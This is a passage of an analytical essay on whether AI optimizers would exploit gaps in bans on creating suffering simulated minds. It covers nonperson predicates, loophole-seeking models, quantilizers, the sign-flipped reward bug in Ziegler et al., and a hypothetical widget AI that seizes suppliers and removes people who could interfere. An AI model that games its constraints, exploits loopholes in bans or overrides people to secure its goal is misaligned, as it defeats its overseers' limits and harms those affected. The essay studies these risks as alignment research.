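Saad gives rough probabilities for simulations that model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. He sees a more than 90% chance that people will run thousands of them within a century, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation intervenes. He gives about a 60% chance that such simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress continues. If they do, he gives a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that they contain conscious minds, and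 a 60% chance that people will do so intentionally. Both could happen, and he gives a 25% chance that neither will.

Together, these figures imply a 45% chance of large-scale simulations with conscious minds, and a 24% chance that people run some of them without knowing that they contain minds. These figures are one philosopher's estimates, and a conscious mind doesn't necessarily suffer. But the 24% chance is a problem for a ban, because people who don't believe a simulation contains minds wouldn't think the ban applied to it.

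### A test for programs that are not people

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test that identifies programs that are definitely not people. Its designers don't need a complete theory of consciousness, because they only have to recognize some programs that aren't people, and the test can leave the rest undecided.

| The program | Answer: "definitely not a person" | Answer: "don't know" |
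|---|---|---|
| A person | Forbidden error | Acceptable |
| Not a person | Correct | Permitted error, though the AI can't use the program |

A test that answers "don't know" to everything never makes the forbidden error, but it would stop the AI from computing anything. A useful test has to clear AI designs, components and models of humans that are good enough for the AI's work. Designers could combine several tests and accept a program if any one of them clears it. For example, a quick test might handle most models, and a more specialized one might handle models of people. The combination is safe only if every test in it avoids the forbidden error.

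Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial predicate to offer. One difficulty is that some harmless-looking classes of program can carry out any computation. A model of gravity, for example, could in principle include an enormous system of moving masses that acts as a computer and runs a person. The predicate also mustn't create a person while checking for one. One of Arbital's commenters points out that if a predicate runs a program to ask whether it feels conscious, the harm may already be done by the time the predicate returns "don't know".

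Leaving the question to a more capable AI could cause the same problem. Suppose its designers ask it to predict how people would define personhood if they had a thousand years to think. The obvious way to find out is to simulate people thinking for a thousand years.

### Whether the next-best model is a loophole

Arbital applies the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy to these rules. If designers forbid an advanced system from using the most effective or obvious ways of modelling humans, the next-best way is "unusually likely to look like a weird loophole" that encodes a person in a form nobody imagined.

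In the comments, Yudkowsky explains this using two definitions of sapience, his word here for the property that makes a program a person. Sapience₀ is the definition people would reach with unlimited time to think. Sapience₁ is the definition the designers actually have, which covers most cases but not all. A ban based on sapience₁ rules out every model that counts as a person under that definition. The best remaining model of a human mind is then unusually likely to be a person under sapience₀ but not under sapience₁. It might even be an ordinary person-like program in scrambled form.

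Yudkowsky generally prefers lists of permitted strategies to lists of forbidden ones, but a permitted list has the same weakness here, because an approved "gravitational model" might secretly encode a human.

Christiano disagreed about how hard the problem is. He would give the AI preferences about its own reasoning, so that it chooses what to think the same way it chooses what to do. The AI wouldn't need to understand Yudkowsky deeply to realize that he would object to a literal simulation of himself. In marginal cases, it could ask a human or avoid the computation, provided this took few resources compared with the rest of the project.

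Yudkowsky replied that the AI might be unable to tell which thoughts are mindcrime without committing it. An AI that didn't simulate people could have many recordings of his views on consciousness and still be confused about how to apply those views to computer programs. Christiano's proposal seems adequate for obvious cases, such as a faithful copy of a known person. Whether it is adequate overall depends on how many useful models are hard to classify and how much the AI would lose by avoiding them.

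### Where useful detail stops

Let *f* be the amount of detail in a model of a person, and let its net value to the optimizer be

10*f* − *f*².

The first term is the value of better predictions, and the second is the penalty for the computation they require. Net value peaks at 25, when *f* = 5. Beyond that, more detail would still improve the predictions, but the penalty would grow by more than their value.

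Whether an optimizer pushes against a ban on creating minds depends on how detailed a simulation can be before it becomes a mind. The table assumes that the ban allows detail exactly up to that point.

| Minds appear above | Best permitted detail | Score | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 8 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| *f* = 3 | 3 | 21 | 4 |

If minds appear only above 8, the optimizer stops at 5 with or without the ban, so a loophole would not raise its score. If they appear above 3, the slope of the curve at the limit is 10 − 2*f* = 4. The ban then lowers the total score by 4 points, and a disguised model with a score of 24 would beat the best harmless one. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible if minds appear above 3, but not if they appear only above 8.

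Designers may also set the limit at the wrong level. Suppose minds appear above a detail level of 3, but the rule permits detail up to 4. The optimizer then goes to 4, where it scores 24 and its models are minds. A limit of 7 would have no effect, because the optimizer would stop at 5 anyway.

A cautious limit of 2 excludes every mind but lowers the score by 9 points, to 16. An accurate ban would lower it by only 4, because it would allow the harmless models between 2 and 3. The cautious limit also raises the shadow price, the rate at which the score improves as the limit is loosened, to 6. Wrongly excluding harmless models is therefore safe in itself, but it gives the optimizer more to gain from any remaining error that admits a mind.

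Cheaper computing can also move the optimum. If the cost falls to *f*²/2, the best level of detail rises to 10, with a score of 50. A limit of 8 now reduces the score to 48 and has a shadow price of 2, although neither the ban nor the value of a good prediction has changed. According to Arbital, with infinite computing power, the most accurate models of humans would almost certainly involve simulating many possible versions of them. How close a real optimizer would come to this depends partly on the resources it had left for simulations.

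A single measure of detail also leaves out what is being modeled. A traffic model could track the exact routes of a million drivers without containing anything like a mind, while a much smaller model of one driver's fears might come closer. An optimizer's models might therefore be well below the threshold for experience on one task and above it on another, and nobody knows where that threshold lies. Yudkowsky asks whether a human mind is the simplest mind that can be sentient. If it isn't, a fairly early AI might cross the threshold while trying to understand its own programmers.

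### Predicting without simulating

There is good reason to doubt that so much detail is useful, because simulation is often an inefficient way to predict. Arbital acknowledges that an AI advanced enough to build detailed models of human intelligence would probably be advanced enough to avoid running them by brute force. Some existing methods, such as particle filters and Monte Carlo algorithms, run many simulated versions of a system, but a more efficient model might work directly with the probabilities of different possibilities, without ever representing one exact, complete person.

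For example, suppose the AI is unsure about 20 yes-or-no facts about Fred. There are 2²⁰ possible versions of him, or slightly more than a million. If the facts are independent and each one adds to or subtracts from the price he is likely to accept for his car, the AI can calculate the average price from 20 probabilities and 20 effects, without simulating any of them.

People also use rough models to predict one another all the time. A commenter on *Nonperson Predicates* wonders whether authors who are cruel to their characters might be torturing people in their heads. The commenter concludes that such simulations probably aren't detailed enough, but an AI's might be.

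The shortcut works less well when the facts interact. Whether Fred accepts a job may depend on how his debts, his marriage and his mood affect one another, and the AI may need to work through those effects much as Fred would. Yudkowsky answers the appeal to abstraction by saying that an element marked "abstract" is still part of the computation, and the interacting whole may still be sentient. This weakens the argument from efficiency, since the one model that covers every possible Fred could still be a mind. It doesn't defeat the argument, because using probabilities still makes a million separate Freds much less likely.

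Designers could also keep an AI from modelling minds except with a narrow class of simple models that they are fairly sure are not sentient. Arbital suggests that some important achievements may be possible under this restriction. It might not hinder a system that designs batteries, but it could greatly hinder one that negotiates treaties.

Other suggestions on Arbital accept some mindcrime. One is that an AI could help people understand consciousness while storing the people it has modelled instead of deleting them, and keeping them happy or at least free of suffering. Another is that designers could ignore the problem until humanity settles other star systems, because the harm before then would be small compared with what is at stake. Even a benevolent objective can conflict with a ban. For example, one commenter on *Superintelligence 12* imagines an AI that mistreats simulations to learn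 how to treat real people well.

### When researchers want to study distress

If an AI models Fred to predict his vote, any suffering in the model is probably a by-product, but it may be difficult to separate from the forecast. If Fred votes as he does because he is miserable, a model that leaves out the misery may predict the wrong vote. On a functionalist view, a model that reproduces everything the misery does may have to reproduce the misery too.

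Saad proposes replacing animal experiments that involve suffering with simulated animals that are unconscious or have only positive experiences. This might work well for testing whether a drug damages the liver. But an animal with only positive experiences would be no use in an experiment on distress, such as a study of panic, because the researchers want to examine the distress itself.

An unconscious model might be enough to study panic. Researchers usually measure heart rates, choices and what people say. If a model without feelings reproduced all of these, its results would be just as useful. The optimizer would need suffering only if its objective rewarded the feeling itself, or if no process without the feeling could supply the data.

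Researchers already simulate distressed people with language models. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), language models played both the user and the assistant. Some users were in serious distress, and in one condition the researchers told the assistant to be sycophantic and not to direct the user to human or professional support. They note that they couldn't have paired a distressed person with such an assistant, and that they used a simulation so no person would be exposed. Some simulated users expressed suicidal thoughts, mostly in a single scenario.

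Replacing human participants with simulated users is a sensible way to protect people if the simulated users feel nothing. Otherwise, the rule that protects human participants would have moved the suffering to minds it doesn't cover.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether an engineered set of beliefs called "Simulation Theology" makes AI systems behave better. As a comparison, researchers would train one version of a model under a threat of shutdown or punishment, to see whether fear alone has the same effect. Because nobody knows whether AI systems have morally relevant interests, the paper recommends limiting threats to those needed for the result. It also recommends outside review, since the investigators who decide which threats are needed want their hypothesis to succeed. A ban on suffering with an exception for necessary experiments would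 have a similar weakness if the optimizer decided which experiments were necessary.

Demand for models of people goes well beyond research. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes how a clinic might simulate patients' responses to treatment, an employer burnout among its staff, and a policymaker public opposition to a policy. Many of these uses may not count as research, so the ethical rules for experiments on people may not apply to them. The paper addresses risks to the people being modeled, not to the models, but a ban that covered only experiments on simulated minds would also miss uses that aren't research. The employer wants only a good estimate of who will leave, so any suffering in its model would be a by-product.

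### What simulated characters might feel

Consciousness may not be enough for suffering. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) distinguishes it from sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a conscious system that lacked either a self-model or negative feelings wouldn't suffer. The threshold for suffering could therefore be higher than the threshold for consciousness. In the numerical example, if consciousness appeared above 3 and suffering only above 6, the optimizer would lose 4 points under a ban on conscious models and none under a ban on suffering.

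The two thresholds may be closer together for models of people than for other software. People have self-models and negative feelings that affect what they do, so both are useful in an accurate model of a person.

Philosophers also disagree about what a simulated character is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks these are best understood as virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not as the underlying model or hardware. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that such characters have minds and persist over time. It responds to the objection that they must be illusions because several models, or several pathways through one model, may produce a single character's replies. It treats the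 question of whether they have minds separately from the question of whether they are conscious.

If characters are tied to conversations, one language model could support a great many characters. Checking how the model behaves in its usual role might then reveal little about a character it plays in a simulation of despair.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a being can have welfare without consciousness. One objection is that if language agents in a virtual world can have beliefs and desires, characters in a novel might have them too. The paper points out that a human placed in a simulation would still have beliefs and desires, so a simulated setting can't rule them out. It also considers whether a general condition on having mental states could exclude fictional characters. *Artificial Persons* (2026) likewise doubts that moral status depends only on sentience. If these papers are right,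 a ban on suffering would miss some moral harm even if it identified every painful experience, because a character could have frustrated desires and feel nothing.

None of this work shows that any present-day character suffers. What characters say is weak evidence of suffering, because a language model trained on human writing can produce a convincing plea for help by continuing the text as a person would. Yudkowsky's detailed model of himself would report experiences because it reproduced the processes behind his own reports, whereas a language model may produce similar reports using only the patterns in the words. But if more accurate prediction of a despairing person's words required a computation that works like despair, training for accuracy would favour that computation.

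## Objectives that have no use for suffering

The standard example of an AI whose objective has nothing to do with minds is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose score is the number of paperclips in the universe. Suffering makes no paperclips, and a suffering mind uses matter that could become paperclips and energy that could run the factories making them. If each unit of suffering uses the resources for 3 paperclips, the score follows the earlier curve 10 − 3*s*, and the shadow price of a ban is zero. Gaps in the ban make no difference either, since the plans they allow score worse than plans without suffering.

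This argument is stronger for more capable optimizers. A badly run paperclip factory might waste power on pointless computations, some of which might involve suffering. An optimizer that made as many paperclips as its resources allowed would eliminate those computations. It would therefore prevent that suffering without a ban, even in kinds of minds that its designers never thought of.

The argument assumes that suffering minds do no useful work, which is uncertain for worker robots and simulations.

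### What an unrelated objective does to the world

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) provide a mathematical setting for the argument. They rate outcomes from −1 to 1 by what a system's designers really want, and compare several ways the system might act.

| What the system does | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Acts without any information about the world or the designers' wishes | Well above 0: useless but harmless |
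| Maximizes an objective unrelated to the designers' wishes | Close to 0 |
| Maximizes the exact opposite of their wishes | Usually far below that |

A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over, but a superintelligent one that maximizes a randomly generated reward might make the world unrecognizable. Marklund et al. call this a catastrophe because almost everything of value would be lost. But they picture the vast majority of possible outcomes as worth about nothing, with only a few being very valuable or very harmful. An objective unrelated to value or harm would produce one of the very harmful outcomes only by accident.

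This result illustrates the indifference argument more than it supports it, because the zero comes partly from the assumptions. To keep the mathematics simple, Marklund and colleagues assume that the best unrelated objective gives an average result no lower than zero. Their main theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is independent of whether a system can bring it about. That assumption fails if the outcomes a powerful optimizer can reach tend to include large numbers of worker minds that suffer. Marklund and colleagues studied how much information designers must supply to avoid a catastrophe, and they don't treat suffering separately from other losses.

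### Variables that the objective leaves out

Stuart Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that an optimizer will often set the variables its objective ignores "to extreme values", and compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. This seems to suggest that an optimizer could push against a ban on suffering even if its objective has no use for suffering.

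Suffering is an unconstrained variable for a paperclip maximizer. Stuart Russell's remark that optimizers often set such variables to extreme values doesn't settle whether suffering would go up or down, because zero is also an extreme value. In AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, he also points out that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources, because they help it succeed at its task. An optimizer short of resources will therefore move each neglected variable in whichever direction frees more of them.

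In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. People always prefer more of each attribute, but raising any of them uses part of a shared budget, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends up at its floor.

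To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute is still above its floor in the final state. The robot could then lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective mentions, and score higher, so the state wasn't final.

A second theorem addresses how bad this is for people, assuming that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Optimizing any incomplete objective then eventually pushes people's overall utility below any given level, whatever method the robot uses, provided some neglected attribute can fall low enough.

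To apply the model to suffering, we have to turn suffering into something people want more of, such as freedom from suffering. The theorem then holds only if freedom from suffering uses up resources. Take a budget of 100 units, with each paperclip using 1 unit, and compare two situations:

- No minds exist yet, and creating a suffering mind would use 3 units. The number of paperclips is 100 − 3*m*, where *m* is the number of such minds. The best choice is *m* = 0.
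- The factory already depends on 10 workers that suffer unless the optimizer spends 2 units on each to prevent it. The number of paperclips is 100 − 2*w*, where *w* is the number of workers it protects. The best choice is *w* = 0, so all 10 suffer.

In the first situation, avoiding suffering saves resources, so the theorem's assumption fails and the optimizer keeps suffering at zero even without a ban. In the second, the assumption holds, and a ban has a shadow price of 2 paperclips per worker. This is the familiar case in which suffering is a by-product of efficient production. The theorem is therefore no evidence that optimizers push every neglected value toward the worst extreme.

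An example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrates the same point, though they use it for another purpose. A system that recommends online content affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers value the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises those to about 7.1 each and lets the other two fall to zero, so the total drops to about 14.1. The system neglects the community but gains nothing by making it miserable, because a well-being of −3 would count as much toward the limit as +3 and leave less room for revenue and engagement.

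Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that has to keep every attribute its objective doesn't mention at its starting value. With a suitable objective, any improvement by the robot's measure is then also an improvement for people. A ban on creating suffering holds one attribute fixed in this way. They point out that doing this for every unmentioned attribute is hard, because the list of things people care about is long and partly unknown.

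### Whether the slightest benefit is enough

Gloor claims that an AI with no explicit preference against suffering would create suffering minds for "even the slightest benefit", which challenges the indifference argument. Two real plans almost never score exactly the same, because they differ in heat, wiring, speed and countless other things. Suffering is therefore unlikely to be completely unrelated to the score. A strict maximizer takes a plan that scores 10.001 over one that scores 10, even if the higher-scoring plan involves suffering.

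The link between how much suffering a plan involves and how well it scores on the objective could as easily be negative as positive. Running a mind that suffers takes resources, and pointless suffering doesn't bring enough benefit to make up for them. If the link is positive, its size matters too, because plans also differ in many other ways.

Suppose 1% of the available plans contain suffering that the ban misses. The scores of these plans and of the remaining plans follow bell curves with the same spread, but the plans with suffering may score higher or lower on average. The table shows roughly how likely the highest-scoring plan is to contain suffering for different gaps between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

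| Average advantage of plans with suffering | Best of 100,000 plans | Best of a billion plans |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| −0.1 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 35% | 77% |

When suffering has no link to the score, a wider search doesn't make it any more likely. If plans that involve suffering score slightly higher, the chance of suffering rises only a little, because other differences between plans usually determine which one is best. If they score much higher, the best plan becomes increasingly likely to involve suffering as the search widens. A large disadvantage, as in the paperclip maximizer's case, almost eliminates suffering.

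The calculation treats each plan as a single package, but an optimizer can often choose the parts separately, which makes Gloor's claim much stronger. If two designs for a worker robot differ only in that one suffers and makes 0.001 more paperclips a day, a strict maximizer picks the one that suffers. With a billion robots, it gains a million paperclips a day. A very small penalty for suffering would reverse the choice, as long as it covered that kind of robot. Gloor's claim, which is about systems with no such penalty, therefore fits best where a design decision can be made on its own.

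### Systems that stop short of the maximum

A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a set score. If the threshold is 9, it has no reason to prefer a plan that scores 10.001 to one that scores 10, and it might take whichever it finds first. A strict maximizer would choose the higher-scoring plan, however small the difference.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a more exact version called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designers start with a base distribution of actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. The system ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top 10%, or some other share. Taylor proved that the expected harm from relying on a 10% quantilizer is at most 10 times that from relying on the base distribution, and at most 100 times for a 1%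 quantilizer.

A 10% quantilizer picks from the top tenth of actions, so it can make an action at most 10 times as likely as it was. If a plan in the coverage gap has a base chance of one in 100,000, the quantilizer picks it at most once in 10,000 times, however well it scores. A strict maximizer picks it every time if it has the highest score.

If plans in the gap make up 1% of the base distribution, however, and they outscore everything else, a 1% quantilizer picks only those plans. Its guarantee is useful only for harms that are rare in the base distribution. *when to use quantilization* states the underlying assumption in terms of a human teacher, who may forget to list some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes that he or she often makes. People have never run trillions of simulated minds, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would be very unlikely to do so. But people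 buy eggs from caged hens every day, and if the ranking ignored the hens, little would steer the quantilizer away from buying those eggs.

A satisficer might also build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach its threshold. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution makes handing decisions to a maximizer very unlikely. Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, partly because each step of a plan with ten unusual steps can become up to 10 times as likely, which makes the whole plan up to ten billion times as likely. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in a comment thread at Forethought, a research group.

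Developers already use a milder restraint with language models. They often penalize a model during later training for straying too far from its original, pretrained behaviour. Marklund and colleagues analyse such a penalty and prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about what the designers want allows some objective, optimized to a limited degree, to beat uninformed behaviour. They don't claim that every objective has a safe setting. The restraint also limits the good a system can do.

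### Landing in the gap by chance

An optimizer can cause suffering without any pressure toward it. Suppose 10,000 plans tie for the highest score and 100 of them fall in the coverage gap. A system that breaks ties at random picks one of those 100 plans 1% of the time.

Forbidding only some of the harmful plans helps a lot if the optimizer would pick one only by chance, but very little if its objective favors them. In the first case, if the designers find and forbid 50 of the 100 harmful plans, the chance of picking one falls from 1% to about 0.5%. But if each of the 100 scores slightly higher than every harmless plan, the optimizer is certain to pick the last one even after the designers forbid the other 99.

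When two options score equally on the objective, any penalty on suffering above zero also makes the system choose the one with less suffering, provided the penalty covers the suffering in question. An indifferent system therefore gives up the least by accepting a preference against suffering, and leaving that preference out is hardest to excuse in such a system.

A base rate of 1% may still be far too high. A system that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of causing suffering, has a 63% chance of causing it at least once. If it makes one such choice in each of ten million galaxies, around 100,000 of them will contain suffering.

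Real systems may not break ties at random. In the model by Marklund and colleagues, the possible results are numbered in a fixed order, and the system breaks ties by picking the result with the lowest number. This rule gives the same answer whenever the same choice comes up, so the suffering would occur in all ten million galaxies or in none.

The order of the list then matters more than the share of plans with suffering. A search that tries simple designs first would favour them, and on Gloor's view they may include minds that can suffer. Sotala and Gloor add that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent system is to create many of them. Nobody knows how simple those algorithms are, so the 1% here is only an illustration, and the true share could be far higher or lower.

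### Goals that are easy to satisfy

The amount of suffering from such accidents also depends on how much computing a system does. Gloor, who credits the idea to Carl Shulman, contrasts a paperclip maximizer with a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe. The maximizer could use any energy it spends on research or simulations to make paperclips instead, while the protector has no such competing use for its energy.

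For example, give each system a million units of energy. If it spends *x* units on forecasting and defence, its chance of losing everything falls to 1/(1 + *x*). The maximizer turns the remaining energy into paperclips, one per unit, so its expected score is

(1,000,000 − *x*) × *x*/(1 + *x*).

The maximizer's score is highest when *x* is about 999, or a tenth of a percent of the energy. The protector's score is its chance of keeping the paperclip, *x*/(1 + *x*), which always rises with *x*, so the protector uses all million units. If one in every thousand of the units used this way goes to computation that suffers, the maximizer causes about 1 unit of suffering and the protector causes 1,000.

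Gloor concludes that designers should avoid objectives of the protector type. He is particularly concerned about reinforcement learners that might seize control of their own reward signal (wireheading). The signal itself takes few resources, but a system that could plan ahead might still colonize other galaxies for protection and research. It would have almost no other use for what it found there.

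In this example, a protector causes more suffering than a maximizer, but a ban that forced it to give up a tenth of its computing would lower its chance of keeping the paperclip by only about one in nine million. The shadow price may therefore have little to do with how much suffering an optimizer causes. Even a tiny penalty could prevent most of this suffering if it applied to the right minds.

One might expect a system with so modest a goal to stop long before it had used a million units. A true satisficer that needed only a 99% chance of keeping its paperclip would stop after 99. But designers can easily build a modest goal that still calls for maximizing. The post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should make 15 widgets and loses points according to the square of its error. If *v* is the number of widgets, its expected score is

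−(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)².

Two factories can both average exactly 15 and score differently. One whose output has a standard deviation of 2 scores −4, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores −0.01. So the AI gains by making its output more predictable. It might build spare capacity, take over its suppliers and remove people who could interfere. It would also gain from predicting those people in detail, which could involve simulating them.

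The two types may differ less in practice. Gloor notes that protectors may be easier to compromise with, so they could end up doing some maximizing for other systems in exchange for benefits. He also proposes that researchers test early systems with "dummy goals" that are easy to program, interesting to work with, and would lead to a decent outcome if a system unexpectedly became very powerful. If his argument about opportunity costs is right, a good dummy goal should leave little energy for anything else.

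### Objectives that are about minds

Paperclips are an extreme case, since designers are more likely to aim for something that people value. An objective that comes close to human values without matching them may produce what Gloor calls a near miss. In one of his examples, an AI fills as much of the universe as it can with human-like beings. Their conditions are supposed to be good for them, but are bad because of a programming mistake or an unforeseen loophole.

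An essay on Reducing Suffering gives a similar scenario, "MisconfiguredMinds". People ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The brains it builds are a little abnormal, and many have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The AI isn't aiming for suffering, so each of these minds probably suffers far less than the worst mind anyone could design, but the objective rewards creating more of them without limit.

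A ban would help only if it did not share the objective's mistake about happiness. If the designers wrote both with the same faulty idea of happiness, the ban would also classify the miserable minds as happy and allow them. A ban with a better test for suffering would stop the plan, and its shadow price would be high because the objective would still reward those minds. Defining suffering independently of the objective would therefore help more here than setting a stricter limit.

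Caring about more kinds of minds could make such a mistake worse. Simulating 28 cows would take about as much computing as simulating one human, by the essay's rough estimate based on neuron counts. Many people who care about animals think a cow matters more than a 28th as much as a human. By their standards, a universe of miserable cows would contain more suffering than one of miserable humans.

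Nearly succeeding at giving an AI human values isn't necessarily worse than failing completely. According to the essay, an AI with nearly human values might know enough to avoid the worst agony, while a paperclip maximizer would have no scruples about simulating people in unbearable pain. An AI that misunderstood sentience might also create far fewer sentient minds.

The essay compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, the idea in economics that tax revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere between. Without any work on aligning AI with human values, hardly any system would come close enough for a near miss, and perfect alignment would leave no error. The risk is highest somewhere in the middle, and nobody knows which side of the peak current research is on.

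People produce near misses as well. Some Buddhists traditionally free captive animals out of compassion. Sellers now trap animals for customers to buy and release, and hunters sometimes wait nearby to recapture released birds. This suffering exists only because the buyers care about animals and want to prevent it.

### Errors that turn a ban around

The most extreme near miss is a sign error. In the essay's "SignFlip" scenario, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, but a fault makes it minimize what it should maximize. By the essay's own account, this is a toy example, and error-correcting memory and independent checks could guard against it. A human typo can reverse a meaning in the same way. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to describe a phishing email as "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The reply helped hackers get into the campaign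 chairman's account, whereas gibberish would have done no harm.

A sign error also occurred in the training of a language model, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers were training the model to write text that people rated highly, and had told the raters to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit. A change to the code reversed the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed another term, which kept the text fluent. The model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found the problem after training had finished. The model was small by today's standards and the damage was trivial, but it had found the forbidden outputs because raters had given them very low ratings.

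A ban on suffering could fail the same way. Add a penalty of *p* points per unit of suffering to the paperclip maximizer's score, and then suppose a fault turns the penalty into a reward. The score becomes

10 − 3*s* + *ps*.

If *p* is 2, the system still loses 1 point per unit of suffering, so it creates none. If *p* is 5, it gains 2 points per unit and creates as much suffering as it can. The threshold is 3, the number of points the objective alone subtracts per unit of suffering. A larger penalty protects better against pressure, but it makes the reversed system far more dangerous.

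A hard constraint fails less badly in this example. If a fault reversed the test so that it allowed only plans with suffering, the optimizer would choose the plan with the least suffering, because suffering would still use resources.

Yudkowsky's principle of separation from hyperexistential risk deals with errors like these. Engineers often accept a design that is close to a serious mistake and simply try to prevent the mistake. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17, for example, is very similar to one that gives −34. Yudkowsky thinks this approach may be the best anyone can do about extinction, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. He wants a wider margin for fates worse than death. He suggests leaving out descriptions of the worst states, and having the people who label examples for an early system give death and anything worse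 the same label, "bad". The system then learns what to avoid without learning which outcome is worst. This would suit a ban with a single forbidden category better than one that penalizes suffering by degree.

A system can be close to maximizing suffering without being under any pressure to cause it. A working paperclip maximizer with a penalty of 5 on suffering gains nothing by causing suffering and would not exploit a gap in its ban. But its designers gave it a measure of suffering and included that measure in its objective, so a single sign error could make it maximize suffering. Without the penalty, it would be further from that outcome but would have no protection against causing suffering by chance.

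The essay on near misses gives a rough way to compare these risks. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that someone could deliberately create. Preventing all of that default suffering would then be worth less, on average, than avoiding a sign error that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The essay calls this calculation simplistic and reaches no firm view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. But the comparison is least favourable to a ban when the objective has no use for suffering, because the ban could then prevent only accidental suffering.
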